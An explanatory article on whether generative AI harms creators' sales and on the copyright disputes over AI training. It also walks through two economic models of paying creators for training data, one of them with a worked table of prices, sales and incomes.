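Authors now have more evidence to offer than they did in June 2025. The genre-fiction study has sales figures for books but does not establish that AI lowered human authors' revenue. The stock-image study has stronger evidence of cause and effect, but it covers images rather than books. Its co-author Samuel Goldberg told Stanford Graduate School of Business that a central question in The New York Times's copyright suit is whether AI output substitutes for the human work that went into it.

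Neither study separates the harm done by AI from the harm done by copying. That would require comparing today's models with models trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books. If those models could write romances that sell equally well, the unlicensed copying did not cause the authors' losses. The MFA experiment comes closest, because readers liked GPT-4o's prose much more after the researchers trained it on an author's complete works. But ordinary models do not get this extra training, and the standard GPT-4o had probably already learned from many copyrighted books.

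No study links lost sales to Llama. That may matter less because the Supreme Court said in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that judges should also consider what would happen if copying like the defendant's became widespread.

Later rulings have not settled the question. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of Westlaw's summaries of court cases to train a rival legal search tool was not fair use. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. If authors win on dilution, AI companies would probably buy licences rather than stop training, so the effect on creators would depend on how the payments work.

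### How payment can reduce sales

In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor, Yang and Yao model a platform that, like Shutterstock, sells creators' work and also generates work on request. They show that paying creators for training data can reduce their sales while raising their income.

The model has two creators with opposite styles, one of whom produces better work. Customers' tastes range evenly between the two styles, and customers value a work less the further it is from their taste. The AI can match any taste exactly, but only if the platform has trained it on both creators' work. Each creator gets a share of the revenue from her own sales. If her income does not cover the cost of staying on the platform, she leaves and takes her training data with her.

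Without payment for training data, creators earn money only from their own sales. The platform earns less if the weaker creator leaves, because the AI then gets worse. The platform therefore keeps the price of human work low enough for the weaker creator to sell just enough to stay.

With payment for training data, the two creators also receive part of the AI's revenue. The weaker creator now stays even if she sells nothing, so the platform no longer has to protect her sales and raises the price of human work. Customers then move to the AI, although it is no better or cheaper than it would be without payment.

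The table applies the model's formulas to values from one of the paper's illustrations, for 1,000 customers, with each unit of value worth 10 dollars. Creators' share of revenue is 30 per cent.

| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of AI work | – | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Sales by the weaker creator | 125 | 49 | 0 |
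| Sales by the better creator | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Sales of AI work | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $103 | $52 | $763 |
| Better creator's income | $351 | $367 | $904 |
| Platform's profit | $1,059 | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Customers' gain (value minus price) | $981 | $621 | $28 |

With payment, the weaker creator loses all her customers but earns about 15 times as much as she would without it. The platform makes less money, so with these numbers it would pay only if the law required it. Customers lose most of their gain, because human work becomes expensive and the platform charges the full value of the AI work. The two systems differ more as AI improves. Without payment, the platform raises the price of AI work and human sales stay the same. With payment, the better creator also stops selling once AI work is as good as hers, and both creators then earn money only from payments.

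The result depends heavily on creators being hard to replace. The model has two creators, and the AI needs both. A stock-image site has tens of thousands of sellers, and an image generator would hardly get worse if one of them left. The site therefore has little reason to protect any one person's sales, even if it doesn't pay creators for training data. Creators would have to leave in large numbers to change that. Some photographers did leave Unsplash when it released their pictures for AI training.

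The model also assumes that a creator who leaves can withdraw her old work. If the platform keeps the right to use that work, it loses much less when she leaves. The model further assumes that the platform's AI earns nothing without the creators' data. If customers could get equally good pictures from a general-purpose chatbot, the platform would have little AI revenue to share.

The figures in the table assume that the platform splits the creators' share of AI revenue equally between them. If it instead paid them according to how much their work improves the AI, about 208 dollars would move from the weaker creator to the better one. A creator whose work hardly improves the AI might then earn too little to stay. Sales of her own work can recover if customers find it hard to get what they want from the AI.

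Payment could encourage human work if it rewarded new work that buyers want. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform where creators can pay the cost of making a work by hand or generate one with AI for free. The AI produces too much of some kinds of work and too little of others. Revenue per work is proportional to (*p*/*q*)^α, where *p* is the number of customers who want a kind of work, *q* is the number of such works on offer, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is one half, doubling the number of works of one kind cuts revenue per work by 29 per cent. Works in short supply earn more, but not always enough to cover the cost of making them by hand.

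In this model, the platform can share some of its revenue with certain creators so that more of them make high-value work by hand. Customers then use the platform more, and its profit rises even after the payments. Because the payment depends on the work and not on how it was made, the platform doesn't need to detect AI. By contrast, Chaimanowong warns that paying for training data by volume, as Shutterstock's Contributor Fund does, can reward people who upload AI work in bulk if the platform cannot detect it.

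Both models are theoretical and use no sales data. Testing them would require a difference-in-differences comparison between a site that began to pay for training data and a similar one that did not.
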